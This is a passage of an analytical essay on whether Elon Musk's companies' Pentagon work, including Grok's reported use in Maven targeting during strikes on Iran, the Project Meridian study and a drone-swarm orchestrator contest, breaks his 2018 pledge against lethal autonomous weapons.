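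The best-known passage concerns Operation Epic Fury, the US name for the war against Iran that began at the end of February. According to the passage, US forces were enabled to deploy "over 2,000 munitions" against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Stanley called this a testament to the "greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model".

Accounts differ on whether Grok or Maven enabled the strikes. The Justice Department's lawyers wrote that Grok had done so "through the Department's Maven Smart Systems". AFP named Maven instead, in a report that Space War ran as *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. Both versions begin the quotation at the word "enabled", so the subject is the lawyers' or the reporter's own wording. AFP's reading, the more cautious of the two, is that Stanley credited the strikes to Maven as a whole and the greater efficiency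 to Grok.

Neither version supports the claim that Grok launched anything. The summary of DiGangi (2026) in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* says the Pentagon revealed that "Grok was used to fire thousands of missiles", but Stanley wrote about munitions that US forces deployed. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* also has a bold headline, but notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own. C4ISRNet adds that Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok in combat.

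He said Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit, and he converted the total to about 1.5 billion words, or up to six million pages. This volume suggests that language models have become a routine part of the work, though we can't tell from it how much of the text concerned targets.

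The pace he described, two thousand targets in 96 hours, averages about one every three minutes. Individual approvals may have taken longer than that, because many people work at once and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before. But outsiders can't tell how real the human check was without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and for how long.

### Was it Grok or Claude?

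The timing is a more basic problem with crediting Grok for these strikes. C4ISRNet places the 96 hours in the first four days of the war, when the language model known to be inside Maven was Claude. Those dates fit CSIS's figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

On 21 February, a week before the war, Scientific American reported that the tools of xAI, OpenAI and Google were not yet running on the military's classified networks. The agreement with xAI became public two days later. The News carried a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, helped the military strike those first 1,000 targets. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude, a competitor of Grok, for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". This is the most specific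 public description of how any language model was used in the war.

The changeover was slow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that putting a model on classified systems takes a lot of work and that he could not just "turn on a few other models". The government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, by Rozouvan and Barton, reports that a Marine Corps colonel told Janes, a defence publisher, on 20 March that the corps would not be using Claude in Maven. Later that spring, CSIS wrote that Anthropic had powered Maven's language functions "to date" and that it was unclear which other models, if any, would be added.

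Stanley may have meant a different four days, later in the war. Grok may instead have been added to Maven unusually fast and been used alongside Claude from the start. Or Stanley may have credited Grok with a result that Maven achieved mostly with Claude. I would say the last explanation fits the other evidence best, except that Stanley wrote under oath and had access to records that reporters did not.

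Stanley also had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable, since his declaration was meant to help end a lawsuit against its maker. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, called the national security argument "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy corporations". The Justice Department argued in the same filing that the court should not review the government's reasons for dismissal, which would have left Stanley's account untested.

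Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit by itself, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026). On 23 October the government filed a new complaint, in which it repeated the figure of 2,000 targets and said Grok had enabled the strikes.

The evidence that Grok has since become part of targeting is much stronger. In June, Stanley described its deployment in Maven in the present tense. On 12 October, xAI's lawyers told a federal appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

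## Does the Pentagon work break the 2018 pledge?

Taking part in the drone-swarm contest probably breaks the 2018 pledge, if the reports about the role of SpaceX and xAI are right. Supplying Grok probably doesn't break it, based on what is public so far. Project Meridian, the Pentagon study that Musk co-directs, is hard to judge before he and his colleagues deliver their recommendations in January 2027.

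### What exactly Musk ruled out

Musk promised not to participate in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, so the pledge covers work on a prototype even if nobody buys it.

The Future of Life Institute's pledge covers only weapons "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention", so a signatory can build a remotely piloted bomber without breaking it, regardless of how many people the bomber kills. Most of the dispute about Musk is about whether a person still picks the targets.

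Musk is the chief executive of SpaceX, which owns xAI, and someone who runs a company that develops a weapon is at least supporting its development. He seems to have signed the pledge only as an individual, but it is therefore a weak defense to say that SpaceX and xAI never promised anything.

### Grok as office and targeting software

Most of Grok's known uses on GenAI.mil are office work, which the pledge doesn't cover. A definition of "support" broad enough to include office work for an army with autonomous weapons would also include selling desks to the Pentagon.

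Maven is a harder case, because people use it to choose what to bomb. The defence is that it is a decision-support system, and nothing in Stanley's court declaration, as reporters have quoted it, suggests that Grok can order a strike. Maven falls outside the pledge by the signers' description of the weapons.

Critics can reply that the signers also stated a broader principle, that people should never leave the decision to kill to a machine. An officer who approves a list of targets without properly reviewing it has more or less left that decision to the machine. The best public evidence for this worry is how quickly people choose targets with Maven.

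The speed is weaker evidence than it looks. Project Maven's founding director said that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data. If that was true of the 2,000 people in the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, software that did all the gathering would have left enough work for about 60, with no less thought for each target. The Army's later exercises used 20 people, a third of that number, and the further reduction could have come from better tools or from less careful checking. It would help to know how long officers spent on each target and how often they rejected the software's suggestion. An officer who has never rejected one probably isn't making decisions, unlike an officer who rejects one in five.

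The evidence doesn't show that Musk broke the pledge by supplying Grok for Maven. The "all lawful purposes" terms are more worrying. Accepting them may not have broken the pledge, but it has made the pledge hard for him to keep.

### Project Meridian

Musk is co-directing the Project Meridian study personally, not through a company. Hegseth announced the study on 30 September 2026 at a Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. The other co-directors are Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives. *Musk, Luckey and Gingrich get 120 days to map America's future wars* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hegseth's commissioning memo lists autonomy and robotics among the fields that will change how wars are fought, along with artificial intelligence, directed energy and biotechnology. Hegseth wants the three men to identify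 the weapons troops will need and propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them. They have 120 days, until 28 January 2027, and part of what they write will be classified.

This work could break the pledge. Demarest reported that Hegseth said it would focus on "discovering, developing and fielding" weapons for the coming generations. If Musk recommends that the Pentagon develop drones that choose their own targets, he will plainly have supported the development of autonomous weapons.

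But he may not recommend that. "Autonomy" also covers cargo aircraft that fly themselves and robots that clear mines, and Musk could propose armed drones that wait for a person's approval. He could even use the study to argue for limits, though this would be awkward because Hegseth has said that Meridian is not about new strategies or policies, and a rule that a person must approve each attack would be a policy.

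In the same speech, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start by 1 October 2027. It will have a four-star commander, its own budget and the authority to buy equipment. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) describes its job as advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services. Musk has no announced role in the command, but it would be an obvious customer for any drones he and his colleagues recommend.

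Turse (2026) argued in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* that Hegseth had put military contractors in charge of planning the military's future, with "innumerable conflicts of interest". McQue and Bowman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that SpaceX and Anduril could benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons. For example, if Musk recommends drone swarms, the Pentagon may buy the software for them through a contest that his own companies reportedly entered.

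A conflict of interest does not in itself breach the pledge, however. Musk could profit from recommending remotely piloted drones without breaking his promise, and he would break it by recommending autonomous weapons even if only his competitors made them. Much of the criticism Turse collected is about waste. One former Pentagon official expected the new command to be a financial "fiasco".

Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, made the objection closest to the pledge. Murphy told Turse that the command was meant to "cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need". Hegseth had suggested that troops would test new weapons on real battlefields whenever possible.

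### The drone-swarm contest

The contest is the strongest case against Musk because the companies in it build software for directing drones. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, launched it on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and offered prizes of up to $100 million. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes the goal as software that turns a commander's spoken or typed orders into instructions for a fleet of drones. At present, each drone needs at least one trained operator for all but the simplest tasks. With this software, which the Pentagon calls an orchestrator, one person without special training could direct many drones of different kinds on land, at sea and in the air.

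The companies work in short stages, or sprints, and those that fail one are eliminated. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026), which relies largely on Bloomberg's reporting, describes five phases over six months. The companies first work only on software, which they must then run on real drones. Later they add "target-related awareness and sharing", which presumably means that the drones detect targets and share that information with each other. The last stage covers everything from "launch to termination".

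That phrase could mean the destruction of a target or just the end of a mission. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* takes it to include attacking targets. This is probably right, because a Pentagon official said at the launch that the software would "directly impact the lethality" of the drones.

All that is known about Musk's part comes from unnamed people who told Bloomberg that SpaceX and xAI were competing and would work on the whole project. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it independently. Bloomberg's sources were apparently well informed about the contest as a whole, since they also described several other companies' plans, but neither SpaceX nor xAI is known to have confirmed the entry.

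No winner has been announced. The six-month contest should have ended in the summer, but on 19 November the Pentagon said it would publish the results when the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). SpaceX and xAI may have reached the last stage or been eliminated in the first. The result has limited bearing on the pledge, because Musk also ruled out taking part in development, and a company that competes to develop a weapon has taken part even if it loses.

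### Does a person still command the swarm?

Musk's best defence is that the orchestrator exists to carry out a person's orders. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why. NextGen Defense reported that the drones must also stay within limits the operator sets.

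But a person can command a swarm without choosing its targets. An officer who says "destroy those three tanks" has chosen them, but if the order is "destroy any tanks in the valley," the software chooses, and the swarm is an autonomous weapon even though a person gave the order in plain English. The Pentagon requires the operator to understand the system, but this doesn't show which kind of order the Pentagon means, because an operator can understand that a drone is about to attack a truck they have never seen.

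The instructions to contestants suggest the software will have to make some of these choices. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes a sample order that tells drones to hold position and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To follow this order, the software has to decide by itself what counts as a threat, though the order doesn't tell the drones to attack.

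The software also has to work when enemy jamming or terrain cuts the connection to the operator, and it may eventually have to run without any connection to the cloud. Without a connection to the operator, a person can't approve each attack. The developers could keep within the pledge by making the drones hold fire whenever they lose contact. But such a swarm would be much less useful against an enemy who is good at jamming, so the Pentagon has a strong reason to want one that keeps fighting. The organisers clearly thought about the problem, because they asked for displays that prevent "false assumptions of control".

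A military experiment from the same month shows how hard this is to judge from outside. Breaking Defense thought the test was related to the contest. In 90 seconds of video, one drone led three others that crashed into three simulated tanks almost at once. The narrator said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit", but Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. The swarm was an autonomous weapon, or close to one, by the narrator's account, but not by Auterion's.

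Tangermann's charge that Musk now wants to build the killer drones he used to oppose therefore goes somewhat beyond the evidence. SpaceX and xAI may have designed a system in which a person picks every target. But they reportedly signed up for the whole project, including the stages that deal with targets, under rules that require the software to work without contact with its operator. Someone trying to keep the 2018 pledge would probably not have entered on those terms without stating a limit, and Musk is not known to have stated one.

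### What the other companies did

OpenAI did state a limit when it supported a bid led by the software company Applied Intuition. The Decoder reported that OpenAI would only turn spoken and other instructions into digital commands, and would not operate the drones, integrate weapons or select targets. Several defence officials wanted roughly the same limit. They told Bloomberg that generative AI makes too many errors to control how the drones behave and should only translate orders.

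The pledge might rule out even OpenAI's narrow role. If the finished swarm chooses whom to kill, the company that built its voice control has supported it. But OpenAI's role shows that a company could take part in the contest without working on the targeting.

Google withdrew from the contest altogether. It is the closest comparison to Musk among the contestants because its AI lab, DeepMind, had signed the 2018 pledge as an organisation. The Pentagon had accepted Google's proposal, but on 11 February the company told the government that it would go no further, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The decision followed an internal ethics review. Nothing public ties the review to the pledge, and Google had been willing to submit a proposal. But it withdrew five days before Bloomberg revealed that SpaceX and xAI had entered, so it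 wasn't reacting to the attention that story brought.

Anthropic's conduct helps Musk's case a little. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that the company submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its red lines. Anthropic must have thought that a company could enter the contest without building a fully autonomous weapon. Musk could say the same, but Anthropic was trying to get its limit on such weapons in writing at the time.

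### No law forbids it, and rivals will build them anyway

Musk's defenders can point out that all of this is legal. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, and the main American rule is a Pentagon policy from 2012, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon almost exactly as the pledge's signers did, but doesn't ban such weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

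Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's policy is closer to putting drones under human judgment than under a human. A commander might study a valley, conclude that only enemy tanks are there, and release a swarm to destroy them. That use of judgment may well satisfy the directive, even though the drones picked the tanks. A weapon can therefore meet the Pentagon's rule and still be the kind Musk promised not to support. The Pentagon's leaders can also change the directive themselves, because it is not an act of Congress.

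Legality is a poor defence. The signers made the pledge because the laws they wanted did not exist, so if obeying the law were enough to keep it, the pledge would have ruled out nothing when Musk signed it.

The argument about rivals is more serious. China and Russia may well build autonomous weapons whatever Musk does, and a country without them could lose a war to one that has them. After four years of drone war in Ukraine, someone who believed in 2018 that restraint could prevent an arms race might reasonably think the race has already begun.

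But the signers made their promise partly to avoid starting such a race themselves. The argument is also weaker for a company than for a country. Several other companies wanted to build the orchestrator, so the Pentagon would probably have got one without SpaceX and xAI.

Even if the argument about rivals is right, it is a reason for Musk to drop the pledge and doesn't show that he has kept it. Someone with a good reason to break a public promise would normally say that they were breaking it.
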